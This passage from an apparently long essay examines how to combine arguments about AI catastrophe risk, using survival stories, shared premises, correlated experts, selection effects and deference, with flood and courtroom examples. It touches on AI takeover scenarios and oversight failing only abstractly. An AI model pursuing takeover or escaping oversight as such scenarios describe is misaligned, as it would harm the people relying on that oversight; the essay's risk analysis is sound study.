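| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
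| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chance of survival, which is only about 3 times as high for the strong optimist (99.99%) as for the pessimist (34%).

They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, extremely powerful AI systems have at least a 20% chance of emerging. To keep the total risk below 5%, an optimist must then put the chance that at least one of alignment and oversight succeeds above 75%. They call this a strong attitude, but giving each of the two a 50% chance already yields 75%. Much lower risk estimates do need strong views, since a risk below 1% would require a chance of success above 95%.

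Their doubts about oversight depend on the period they consider, a few thousand years. Even a 0.1% risk of destruction each year, if independent across years, gives a 63% risk over 1,000 years. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not cases in which AI only has political control. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which cover the period to 2070, or with estimates of AI catastrophe as defined here.

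### Dividing up the future

Soares argues that many things must go right for humanity to survive, while Cappelen and colleagues argue that there are several ways to survive, but their models are compatible. Soares's requirements mostly apply to the alignment story. Suppose this story needs five things, each with an independent 80% chance, so it has a 33% chance of succeeding. If it were the only way to survive, the chance of ruin would be 67%. If a technical plateau also has a 10% chance of preventing ruin, a ban 20%, and oversight 20%, each given that the others fail, the chance of ruin is 39%.

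We can frame almost any argument to make either outcome sound unlikely. A cellar stays dry only if the river stays low and the pipe holds, but it floods only if water gets in, the pump fails and nobody notices in time. Cappelen and colleagues point out that denying any one premise in an argument for catastrophe gives a survival story. Carlsmith's six premises therefore give six ways to avoid the catastrophe he describes, and his 5% is the chance that all six fail.

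In a comment on *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala himself allowed that one could also treat the proposed responses to the danger as disjunctive, since any of them might succeed. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, asks readers to judge sceptics by all their arguments together, not by the arguments' average quality. Sceptics can then be right even if most of their arguments fail, as long as one identifies something that would prevent catastrophe.

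The labels would make no difference if people considered every possibility and gave each the right probability, but in practice people leave some out, and then it matters which side they listed. Suppose somebody thinks of routes to catastrophe with a total probability of 20% and routes to survival with a total of 60%, and misses the remaining 20%. They will put the risk at 20% if they add up the routes to catastrophe, but at 40% if they add up the routes to survival and assume that everything else ends badly. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) describes the survival-story approach as a reversal of the usual starting assumption, since one starts by assuming destruction and then asks what could save us.

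In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) treats estimates from survival stories as upper bounds on the risk and estimates from destruction stories as lower bounds, and recommends making both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. His example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He adds that a fifth category called "everything else" wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

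The bounds hold only if the probabilities behind them are sound. If a destruction story leaves out a condition, as some of the cryonics estimates may have done, the supposed lower bound may be too high.

Cappelen and colleagues accept both the extra story and the point about upper bounds, and call their four stories just one useful way of dividing up possible futures. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They think it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have seen many guests miss parties but nobody has seen what happens after extremely powerful AI arrives.

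## What a shared premise does to the combined weight of arguments

A list of routes to a catastrophe, or of reasons to expect one, can look stronger than it is if every item depends on the same premise. A family may worry that its cellar will flood from the river, the drains, the gutters, the garden pond or the groundwater, but all of these depend on wet weather, so none will cause trouble in a dry winter.

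### Routes that need the same premise

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a wet winter, and that each of the five sources has an independent 30% chance of flooding the cellar if the winter is wet and no chance if it is dry. In a wet winter, the chance that none of them floods it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of a flood is about 83%. Because a wet winter is 50% likely, the overall chance of a flood is half that, or about 42%.

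In general, let *p* be the probability of a premise P that every route needs, and let *qᵢ* be the probability that route *i* leads to the outcome if P is true. If the routes are independent once P is true, the total is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ)].

The part in square brackets is a probability, so it is at most 1 and the total is at most *p*. This is the *cap*, the most support that a stack of arguments can give when they all depend on one shared premise. If a cellar floods only in wet winters, and half of all winters are wet, it floods in at most half of all winters.

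Each of the five sources has a 15% chance of flooding the cellar, which is half of 30%. Someone who didn't know that all five depend on the weather might treat them as independent.

| Number of routes | All need a wet winter | All independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 28% |
| 5 | 42% | 56% |
| 10 | 49% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 96% |

Wrongly treating the routes as independent hardly matters with two routes but nearly doubles the total with twenty. Each additional weather-dependent route also raises the total by less. Going from five such routes to twenty raises it from 41.6% to just under 50%, while adding one burst pipe that has a 15% chance in any weather to the original five raises it to 50.4%.

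The cap also limits how far a long list of routes can settle a disagreement. Two people may agree on twenty routes, each with a 30% chance if P is true, while one thinks P is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. Their totals are then about 10% and 90%, and adding another route would not bring them closer.

We could get the right answer without mentioning P by asking how likely each route is if all the earlier ones have failed. If the first four sources leave the cellar dry, the probability that the winter is wet falls from 50% to 19%, so the fifth has only a 6% chance of flooding it instead of 15%. But it is easier to follow Carlsmith's advice to Soares and make the underlying fact a premise of its own.

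### Evidence that bears on one premise

A shared premise also caps the combined weight of evidence, though the arithmetic is different. The neighbours' cellar, which is on higher ground, floods in 10 winters out of 100. Nine of those 10 winters are wet, and so are 27 of the 90 winters without a flood.

| | Wet winters | Dry winters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No flood | 27 | 63 | 90 |
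| All | 36 | 64 | 100 |

In autumn the neighbours look for signs of a wet winter, such as a long-range forecast or an unusually warm sea. Nine of the 36 wet winters bring a flood, so even if the neighbours knew that the winter would be wet, they should put the chance of a flood at 25%. Signs of rain can at most make them certain of a wet winter, so no number of signs should raise their estimate above 25%.

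A wet winter has a probability of 0.9 if there is a flood and 0.3 if there isn't, so its likelihood ratio for a flood is 3. If each sign bears on the flood only by making a wet winter more or less likely, the signs' combined ratio can't exceed 3.

To see how quickly the signs approach this limit, let *a* be the probability of P if the conclusion is true, *b* its probability if the conclusion is false, and *k* the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence for P. The ratio of that evidence for the conclusion is

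(*ak* + 1 − *a*) ÷ (*bk* + 1 − *b*).

If *k* is 1, the evidence does not change the probability of P, and the result is 1. As *k* grows, the result approaches but never reaches *a*/*b*, P's own ratio.

Suppose the neighbours find five signs, each four times as common before a wet winter as before a dry one, and each independent of the others once we know which kind of winter is coming. Each sign alone has a ratio for a flood of 3.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.95. If they multiply the five ratios, they get 28, which raises the probability of a flood from 10% to 76%. The correct method is to multiply the ratios for P first, which gives a *k* of 4⁵, or 1,024. The ratio for a flood is then 2.99, which raises the probability from 10% to only 25%.

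| Signs found | Correct ratio | Correct probability of a flood | Ratio from multiplying | Probability from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 18% | 1.95 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23% | 3.8 | 30% |
| 3 | 2.90 | 24% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 2.97 | 25% | 14.4 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.99 | 25% | 28.0 | 76% |

The multiplication goes wrong mostly because it underestimates how often all five signs appear without a flood. Suppose that 30% of winters without a flood are wet, and that each sign appears before 80% of wet winters and 20% of dry ones. Each sign then appears before 38% of the winters without a flood, so treating the signs as independent implies that all five appear before only 0.8% of those winters. The true figure is about 10%, because all five signs often appear before a wet winter.

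Evidence against P can have a larger effect. If the neighbours learn that the winter will certainly be dry, the probability of a flood falls from 10% to 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The signs can at most triple the odds of a flood, whereas disproving P divides them by 7. When someone relies on several arguments that share a premise, a good objection to that premise can therefore change the odds by a larger factor than any number of further arguments for it.

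### Cascaded inference

Lawyers knew about this problem long before people argued about AI. A witness's statement that the defendant was at the crime scene is evidence of guilt only because it is evidence that the defendant was there. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, call reasoning with such a step between the evidence and the final question *cascaded inference*. There can be several steps. If a witness reports seeing the defendant's car, the jury has to infer that the car was there, then that the defendant was, and then that the defendant committed the crime.

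If a witness's reliability doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty, Schum and Martin's formula for the value of the testimony reduces to the one for the signs of rain, with the defendant's presence replacing the wet winter. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, had already worked out the combined ratio for any number of unreliable sources reporting the same event, which depends on how reliable each source is and how much the event itself matters. If the jury fully believes the first witness, a second who reports the same event normally adds nothing.

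Schum and Martin also define a measure of how redundant one event is once we know of another. It is 0 if the event keeps its full value and 1 if it has no value left. By this measure, the second of the five signs of rain is 55% redundant after the first, and the fifth is 99% redundant after the other four.

They prove that a chain of inferences can be no stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is, as long as each event depends only on the event at the next step up. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for P, but P has a ratio of only 3 for the conclusion. The evidence then has a ratio of just under 3 for the conclusion. If the two numbers are swapped, so that weak evidence supports a nearly decisive premise, the ratio is about 2.8. Arguments that share the premise P are capped as in the first case, because adding more of them strengthens the link that was already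 strong and leaves the weak one unchanged.

Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, give an example based on a real rape trial. DNA on the woman's clothing matched the accused man's, and about one person in 100 would have matched, so the match had a likelihood ratio of 100 for the claim that the DNA was his. But nobody disputed that the two had been together, so the DNA could have got there innocently, and in Fenton and Neil's model the match's likelihood ratio for guilt was only 4.8.

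A more precise test would barely have helped. If a guilty man would certainly have left DNA and an innocent one would have left it one time in five, a match with a likelihood ratio of 100 for the DNA being his has a likelihood ratio of 4.8 for his guilt. Raising the first ratio to ten million would raise the second only to about 5.

Multiplying the arguments' likelihood ratios can also make their combined weight look too small. Schum and Martin point out that the value of testimony depends on both the likelihood ratio of the reported event and how rare the event is. An event with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 under the two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 4, and so does one with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. But evidence with a ratio of 10 for the event has a ratio of 2.4 for the conclusion in the first case and only 1.25 in the second, because the rarer event is still improbable after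 the evidence.

In the second case, another equally good piece of evidence raises the combined ratio from 1.25 to 2.5, whereas multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.6. The second piece adds more than the first because the first has made the event believable. Multiplying understates the support until there are seven pieces of evidence, when the product passes the cap of 4. So someone who starts out thinking a shared premise is very unlikely shouldn't dismiss the second or third argument for it as repetition.

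### Partial overlap

Most sets of arguments fall between complete overlap and complete independence. Fenton and Neil describe a DNA match with a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness with a ratio of 5, for the claim that a suspect left the DNA at a crime scene. If the two are independent, the combined ratio is 500. If the eyewitness already knows about the match, they are more likely to identify the suspect whether or not the claim is true, and their ratio drops to 3. The combined ratio is then 300, still three times that of the match alone.

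Even a weak argument can take the total past the cap if it doesn't rely on P. The neighbours' five signs of rain bring the probability of a flood to 25%. If they then find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 that is conditionally independent of the signs, the probability rises to 28.5%, which is higher than any further signs of rain could have taken it.

Fenton and Neil's most detailed example shows a bigger jump. Somebody committed a crime in a pub with 100 people in it, and the suspect admits having been there earlier that day. A DNA match shows almost conclusively that the DNA in the pub is his, with a ratio of 8,286, but the ratio for his guilt is only 8.56. Then one witness testifies that he looks like the offender, and another that he confessed in jail. Both witnesses are only "possibly reliable", but their testimony raises the ratio for guilt to 8,747 and the probability of guilt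 from under 1% to about 90%. It has this effect because his earlier visit, which could explain the DNA, doesn't explain the testimony.

Evidence can also support P while counting against the conclusion. In the rape case, the amount of DNA was tiny. Fenton and Neil assume a 10% chance of finding so little if the man was guilty and an 80% chance if he was innocent but the DNA was still his. With this included, the combined evidence still strongly supports the claim that the DNA was his, but its ratio for guilt falls to 0.6, so it now favours the defence. The formula for the cap assumes that evidence affects the conclusion only through P, but the amount of DNA also bears on guilt directly.

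For numerical estimates, there is a standard way to measure partial overlap. Suppose that *n* forecasters estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*. Part of each error is common to all of them, and the rest is the forecaster's own. Averaging makes their own errors cancel out but leaves the common error untouched. If *s*² is the variance of a single error, the variance of the average is

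*rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*.

For *m* independent forecasters the variance would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same remaining error as *n* correlated experts, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains. As *n* grows, this effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors.

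| Correlation *r* | Value of 5 sources | Value of 20 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth less than two independent ones. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, the 241 language models that Kauk questioned would be worth fewer than ten independent sources. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, aim to give a geometrical intuition for why an additional correlated expert usually adds very little, a result they call surprising.

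Clemen and Winkler's formula is about errors in estimates, so it applies only loosely to arguments. For likelihood ratios, we can ask how many independent pieces of evidence would give the same combined ratio. Each sign of rain has a ratio of 1.95 by itself and the five together have 2.99, which is what about 1.6 independent signs would give. Adding more such signs could never raise that number above 1.65. The correlation between two signs in winters without a flood is 0.32, and putting it into the formula gives 2.2 independent signs instead of 1.6, with an upper limit of about 3 instead of 1.65.

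### When overlap costs little

Sharing a premise barely lowers the combined weight of arguments if the premise is nearly certain. Suppose the probability of P is 95%, and five routes that need it each have a 15% chance overall. Their combined probability is 55%, compared with 56% if the routes were independent.

Several of the ten arguments that AI Impacts lists assume that AI systems will become much more capable than people. The arguments from competent agents, a second species and loss of control through inferiority all rely on some version of this premise. A reader who is 95% sure of it can mostly ignore the overlap, although the arguments may share other, less certain premises. If a reader thinks it is 50% likely, the three arguments together can't justify a probability of catastrophe above 50%.

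The same holds for evidence. If P has a probability of 0.99 when the conclusion is true and 0.95 when it is false, five items of evidence that each favor P by a ratio of 4 raise the conclusion's probability from 10% to 10.4%, while the mistaken multiplication gives 11.5%. P was already very likely, so counting it five times causes only a small error.

Overlap also makes little difference if the total is far below the cap. If five routes need a premise with a probability of 50% and each has only a 1% chance, their combined chance is 4.8%, against 4.9% if they were independent. If each of the neighbours' signs were only 1.1 times as common before a wet winter as before a dry one, the five would raise the probability of a flood from 10% to 12.7%, and multiplying would give 12.9%. Someone with only a few arguments, all very weak, can therefore usually multiply them without much error.

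Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, gives a more general reason not to worry about ignoring dependencies. She shows that when the ratios of dependent pieces of evidence are multiplied, the error from ignoring one dependency can offset the error from ignoring another. She also ran simulations with random probabilities, in which every piece of evidence depended on the others, and measured the error in the probability of the evidence given one hypothesis. The error averaged 0.057 with two pieces of evidence and 0.037 with four.

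These results are less reassuring for arguments that share a premise. A particular combination of four findings has an average probability of only about 1 in 16, or 0.0625, so an error of 0.037 is more than half of it. In the neighbours' case, treating the signs as independent understates the probability of seeing all five by only 0.07 if there is a flood and 0.09 if there isn't. But these errors make the probability too low by a factor of 1.3 with a flood and 12 without one, so the likelihood ratio comes out more than nine times too high. The dependencies in Renooij's simulations were random, whereas a shared premise makes every pair of signs more likely to occur together.

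### Premises that arguments share and premises that one argument needs

Philosophers who study argument structure call premises *linked* when they form a chain, like Carlsmith's six, and call reasons *convergent* when they support a conclusion separately, like those in Sinick's stack. When several arguments share a premise, it is linked with different premises in each, and the arguments still converge on the same conclusion.

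For example, suppose one argument has premises P and A, and another has premises P and B. P has a probability of 50%, A and B have 60% each, and all three are independent. Each argument has a 30% chance that both its premises are true, and the chance that this holds for at least one argument is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²), or 42%. Someone who overlooked the shared premise would get 51%. Someone who mistook the two arguments for a single one that needs P, A and B would get 18%.

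People can make either mistake with the same list, because lists seldom show which premises belong together. In *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, Goddu argues that Robert Yanal's popular test for telling the two structures apart doesn't correctly identify convergent arguments. Roughly, the test counts reasons as convergent if the support they give together is the ordinary sum of the support they give separately. Shared premises are one problem for such a test. The two arguments in the example are separate reasons, since either would be enough if its premises were true, but together they give 42%, while an ordinary sum would give 51%.

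In the same example, refuting A lowers the 42% to 30%, because the other argument still stands, but refuting P lowers it to zero. Proving A raises it only to 50%, while proving P raises it to 84%. A critic and a defender of these arguments would therefore both do better to investigate P than to argue over A or B.

When the conclusion might also be true without P, its probability has two parts:

P(conclusion) = *p* × P(conclusion if P is true) + (1 − *p*) × P(conclusion if P is false).

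Further routes that need P increase only the second factor of the first part, and further evidence for P increases only *p*. Neither factor can go above 1. In the example of the family's cellar, extra routes could raise the chance of a flood from 42% to at most 50%, while proof of a wet winter would raise it to 83%. Both together could raise it almost to 100%. So when one factor is near its limit, a defender may still be able to raise the total by increasing the other.

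An argument for a shared premise should not be counted as a separate argument alongside those that rely on it. One commenter under the AI Impacts list worried about AI for reasons that weren't among the ten, and when Young asked what they were, the answer included "instrumental convergence arguments". If some of the ten already need instrumental convergence, a good argument for it makes that premise more probable, and so raises the cap on their combined weight. It should not also count as an eleventh reason with its own likelihood ratio.

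## Arguments that come from the same source

Arguments can overlap without sharing a premise, because one process may have produced them all or chosen which of them we hear. Suppose a company that sells flood barriers tells a family to worry about the river, an old pipe, the clay soil and a crack in the cellar wall. The four reasons are largely unrelated, and each may be true. But if the company could find four such reasons for almost any house, the family has learned very little about theirs. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the arguments we hear are not a fair sample of those that exist.

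### One cause behind many good signs

Sinick came to think that the biggest weakness of relying on many weak arguments was probably that they can all come from the same source. He suspected that when careful people go wrong with the method, a single selection effect has usually shaped all their evidence. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues think the sector is a good investment, the plan looks sound, and the founders are impressive. But the sector is in a bubble. The bubble explains the growth, the colleagues haven't noticed it either, popular ideas have influenced the investor's view of the plan, and impressive people are joining because everybody is.

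A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that one start-up in five is a good investment, and that a quarter of the good start-ups and a quarter of the bad ones are in a bubble. In a bubble, each sign independently appears for 90% of companies, good or bad, so the signs are useless as evidence. Outside a bubble, each sign appears for 70% of good companies and 20% of bad ones. Overall, each sign appears for 75% of good companies and 37.5% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.

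| Good signs seen | Probability the company is good | Probability from multiplying the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 67% |
| 4 | 34% | 80% |

Evidence for a shared premise always helps a little, up to the cap, but here the third and fourth good signs should lower an investor's confidence in the company, because each further sign makes a bubble more likely. After four signs, the chance of a bubble is 82%. An investor who could rule out a bubble should be 97% confident in the company, so checking for one is far more useful than a fifth good sign.

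Sinick didn't know whether such cases happen in practice, though he thought it very possible. A milder case appears in the comments on Karnofsky's GiveWell post, where he gave four reasons to expect a baseball team to win: it wins more than half its games, its opponent loses more than half, its starting pitcher has a winning record, and it is playing at home. The pitcher's record partly repeats the team's, because a pitcher gets credit for a win only when the team wins.

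### Arguments that somebody went looking for

The commenter who preferred a few strong arguments to many weak ones thought that we can easily come up with weak arguments for the side we favour and dismiss the other side's, but that it is much harder to make an argument rigorous just because we want it to be. Another critic suspected that people find weak arguments for a position mainly because they believe it, and less because it is true.

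Suppose each attempt to find a respectable argument for a claim succeeds 40% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a failure has a ratio of 0.75. If the attempts are independent, the strength of the evidence from five arguments depends on how many attempts it took to find them.

| Attempts made | Arguments found | Combined ratio | A probability of 10% becomes |
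|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.43 | 4.5% |

A listener hears the same five arguments however many attempts it took to find them. If it took 20, the five arguments count against the claim, because a true claim would have yielded about eight. People who worry about AI have presumably tried many times over the years to find reasons for their worry, and nobody has counted the failed attempts.

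Yudkowsky described an extreme case in *The Bottom Line*, an essay on rationalisation. A driver whose brakes squeal, and who doesn't want to pay for new ones, can look for reasons why the car might not need fixing. Those reasons don't make the driver any safer, because safety depends on the rule that picked the conclusion, which is never to repair anything expensive. Yudkowsky meant this as a caution about one's own thinking, and warned against using it to dismiss conclusions one dislikes.

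Selection can also happen without bad faith. The commenter imagined somebody surrounded by "Blues", who hears many weak arguments for Blue positions and few for Green ones. This person would do better to ignore the number of arguments and compare the strongest on each side, ideally after improving the Green one. Suppose each side has ten arguments, with strengths drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the person hears eight Blue arguments and two Green ones. The strengths add up to 4 for Blue and 1 for Green on average, although the two sides are equally good. The strongest argument heard averages 0.89 for Blue and 0.67 for Green. Comparing the strongest arguments is much fairer but still favours Blue, so the person also needs to look for Green arguments that nobody around them has mentioned.

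The source of a set of arguments can matter even after we have examined each one. The commenter's examples were studies by the same four researchers, and the many arguments for low-carbohydrate diets that someone might learn from one book by the writer Gary Taubes. Evidence that the researchers or Taubes were unreliable would weaken all of their arguments together.

Sinick accepted that selection effects and hidden dependence were serious weaknesses of his approach. He thought motivated reasoning was less of a danger than it looked, because the weak arguments for a false claim are generally weaker than those for its opposite, and someone who considers both sets together should notice the difference. But this works only if the person's list of opposing arguments is about as good as the list for their own side, which is unlikely if most people around them share their view.

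### Does a growing list of arguments weaken the case?

Richard Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, had thought the arguments he knew for worrying about AI were aspects of one idea. Then he attended a conference where people's reasons for concern varied more than he had expected. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six serious arguments and thought a person could believe any one of them without believing the others, though he later grouped several of them into one.

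Ngo agreed that more arguments generally make a conclusion more likely, but he thought quality mattered much more than quantity. He also saw the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusions while the reasons for them change, this is a warning sign of motivated reasoning, especially if people think the conclusions are socially important.

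Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions from the early days, thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the danger widely known. He said that people had made many of the supposedly newer arguments early on, but had not written them up clearly or had not emphasised them. For example, some of Yudkowsky's early proposals took account of the worry that no human can safely hold absolute power. Early writers also wanted a single dominant AI system partly because they feared that competition among many systems would end badly.

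Dai's own example was an argument he had been making for years, which was missing from Ngo's list. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that AI development could lead to that in only a few ways, each of which could easily go wrong. So Ngo's list partly reflected which arguments people had publicised well.

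Ngo apologised and explained that he meant to assess the field as a whole. He thought its members had become more concerned about whether an AI system would adopt the goals its designers intended, and less focused on AI systems rapidly improving themselves. They also took more seriously the dangers of AI built with existing methods, and had criticised the argument that advanced AI must maximise some fixed goal. He offered three possible explanations:

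- New people joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed others.
- Some of the people who made the original arguments changed their minds significantly.
- Readers had misunderstood the original writers, or the writers had overemphasised some of their beliefs, so only the emphasis changed.

Ngo thought that none of these reflected badly on anyone, but that the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. He doubted that any one of them explained most of the change. Another commenter thought the change was mostly one of emphasis, caused by the success of narrow AI systems. If taking over the world needs only a few abilities that engineers can build directly, there is less need to assume that an AI system will first improve itself.

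Dai agreed that some of the changes were real, but thought they were no larger than he would expect in an important field. Ngo answered that he had found more change than he had assumed. This had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from something like "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and made him less confident that the field mattered. Dai eventually accepted that this made sense for somebody who had underestimated the change.

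The size of the effect depends on how often fields that are right revise their reasons compared with fields that are wrong. Suppose that 60% of fields that are right and 80% of fields that are wrong would revise them as much as AI safety did. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, which lowers a probability of 50% to 43%. People who are right often revise their reasons too. Alfred Wegener argued in the 1910s that the continents move, but the forces he proposed were far too weak. Geologists accepted the idea in the 1960s, after new evidence from the sea floor, and explained the movement by a different mechanism.

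Ngo credited Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, with a comparison to nuclear weapons that also makes the variety of arguments less suspicious. Before anyone had built the weapons, people could have worried that they would be used deliberately, go off by accident, start a much larger chain reaction than expected, or destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety is now, but its overall concern would still have been valid.

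These four worries mostly describe routes to disaster, and a powerful technology can be dangerous in many ways. The fear of a runaway chain reaction turned out to be wrong, but the other three did not depend on it. One commenter reduced Ngo's list to a single argument, that a new technology could create many risks. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker as evidence about AI because Barnes and Ngo knew that nuclear weapons had turned out to be dangerous. A critic could probably, with some effort, have found four worries about a harmless technology too.

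A version of Ngo's inference also appears in stock market arguments. *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, a LessWrong post, quotes an investor who had heard so many terrible arguments that AI shares were in a bubble, and so few good ones, that he increased his already large investment in them. The post mostly agrees with his reasoning. A popular subject attracts bad arguments whether or not the claim is true, so the number of bad arguments is weak evidence against it. The apparent failure of so many people to find good arguments is stronger evidence. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly said that if an expert's whole book on a position contained no convincing evidence, he would count that against the position.

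### Did the conclusion stay the same?

Ngo's warning applies to a field that changes its reasons but keeps its conclusion. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows that the conclusion had changed too. He says the argument in *Superintelligence* focuses on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, assumes that AI will become superintelligent in a sudden jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The sudden jump is crucial because it explains how a single system could gain a decisive advantage and why people could not solve the problem by trial and error.

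Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still worried about AI systems' goals. They argued that human values could gradually lose their influence as AI spread through the economy, though Adamczewski thinks they left open whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. These risks don't depend on a sudden jump, but Adamczewski thinks they are rarely existential.

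Some of the newer arguments support the weaker conclusion that AI deserves serious attention. Someone who adds them to the argument in *Superintelligence* to raise the probability of AI catastrophe is counting support for one claim as support for another. Adamczewski also found that writers had generally made the newer arguments in less detail.

Some of the arguments may also be less new than they look. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay argued that the worry about arms races still depends on sudden progress, since otherwise being first would bring little advantage. This does not seem true of every arms race, because countries may also cut corners on safety when the advantage of being first is small or temporary.

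New evidence does not explain the whole shift. A participant in a later discussion among effective altruists pointed out that many of the arguments for gradual AI progress could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had. Another participant suspected that too many people had been deferring to others. He thought the concerns had become more varied partly because some people had raised new ones, and partly because others, such as Christiano, had publicly explained views they might always have held.

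### Agreement that comes from one person

Deference can make one person's opinion look like many. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that most efforts to reduce existential risk assume that AGI will arrive within a decade, and that this consensus is weaker than it seems. If ten people hold a view and seven of them took it from Yudkowsky, there are at most four independent opinions, his and those of the other three. If he is wrong, so are the seven who deferred to him.

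Who chooses to study a subject can also skew the range of opinion about it. One writer said that almost everybody who had engaged with the arguments for AI risk thought the risk was serious, with Robin Hanson as perhaps the only exception. A sceptic replied that he had engaged with them too, and that many people working on the problem were fairly optimistic. Even if the first writer was right, people who find an argument unconvincing at the start seldom spend years on it, so those who have studied it for years are not a fair sample.

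### When one of ten arguments fails

Helen Toner and Nick Beckstead worried about a related problem with cluster thinking. Karnofsky had written that a cluster thinker who gives one unconvincing reason for a belief may be weighing many perspectives that are hard to put into words. Toner replied that this looks very much like rationalisation, in which a person whose argument has failed produces another, and asked how to tell the two apart.

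Karnofsky answered that it was often difficult and that he made mistakes in both directions. He wanted people to be slower to dismiss a position, especially if there were other reasons to trust the person who held it. He gave such a person's view intermediate weight until he had enough information to decide.

Beckstead was at least as worried about his own rationalisation. If he had ten arguments for a view, few critics would bother to refute more than one or two, and he could reply that he had others. That reply is fair if the arguments are independent, because the failure of one then weakens the overall case only slightly.

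But if the ten arguments have the same source, refuting one makes the others less likely to be sound. Suppose their author is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of arguments sound, or careless, with 30% sound. At first, each argument has a 60% chance of being sound. If a critic picks one at random and shows that it is unsound, the chance that the author is careless rises to 87.5%, and the chance that each of the other nine is sound falls to 37.5%.

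It also matters how the critic chose the argument. If the critic searched all ten for a bad one, finding it lowers the chance that each of the others is good only from 60% to 57%, because even a careful author will have at least one bad argument in ten about 65% of the time. So someone whose weakest argument has failed can reasonably stay fairly confident, but should worry more if the failed argument was typical or one of the best.

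Karnofsky agreed with Beckstead about the danger, and thought that the openness of sequence thinking might help to prevent it if people invited criticism.

### How to check for a common source

Beckstead suggested re-examining the other arguments whenever one of them is seriously undermined. Sinick suggested looking at how the arguments fail. If they fail in different ways, they are probably independent, but if the failures all have one explanation, as they did with the bubble, the arguments count for little even together. A commenter objected that this still doesn't tell the investor whether to buy. Sinick agreed that scrutinizing arguments closely wouldn't be enough to make someone a good investor, though it could help when combined with his own method.

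In the comments on the GiveWell post, Owen Cotton-Barratt warned against giving full weight to a slightly altered version of a model already counted. If two nearly identical models both estimate a value of 100 and an unrelated model estimates 40, a simple average gives 80, but counting the two similar models as one gives 70. Karnofsky agreed that it was best to keep track of how independent the models are, and conceded that his simplified formula assumed independence and so exaggerated how much each extra model adds.

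Other checks depend on people being open about their reasons. *The problem of graceful deference* asks people to say when they are deferring, so that others can check what Yudkowsky actually thinks, but it doesn't ask them to stop. Adamczewski wanted people who work on AI risk to say which arguments really motivate them. Ngo asked researchers to state which problem they are working on and which assumptions their work relies on.

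Someone with a list of reasons to expect AI catastrophe can also ask how they looked for reasons against it, and whether they stopped looking sooner. AI Impacts includes objections beside its ten arguments, but the same group chose both. Sinick advises consulting opponents, so a reader could show the list to a sceptic and ask which objections are missing.

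## How people in fact judge a set of arguments

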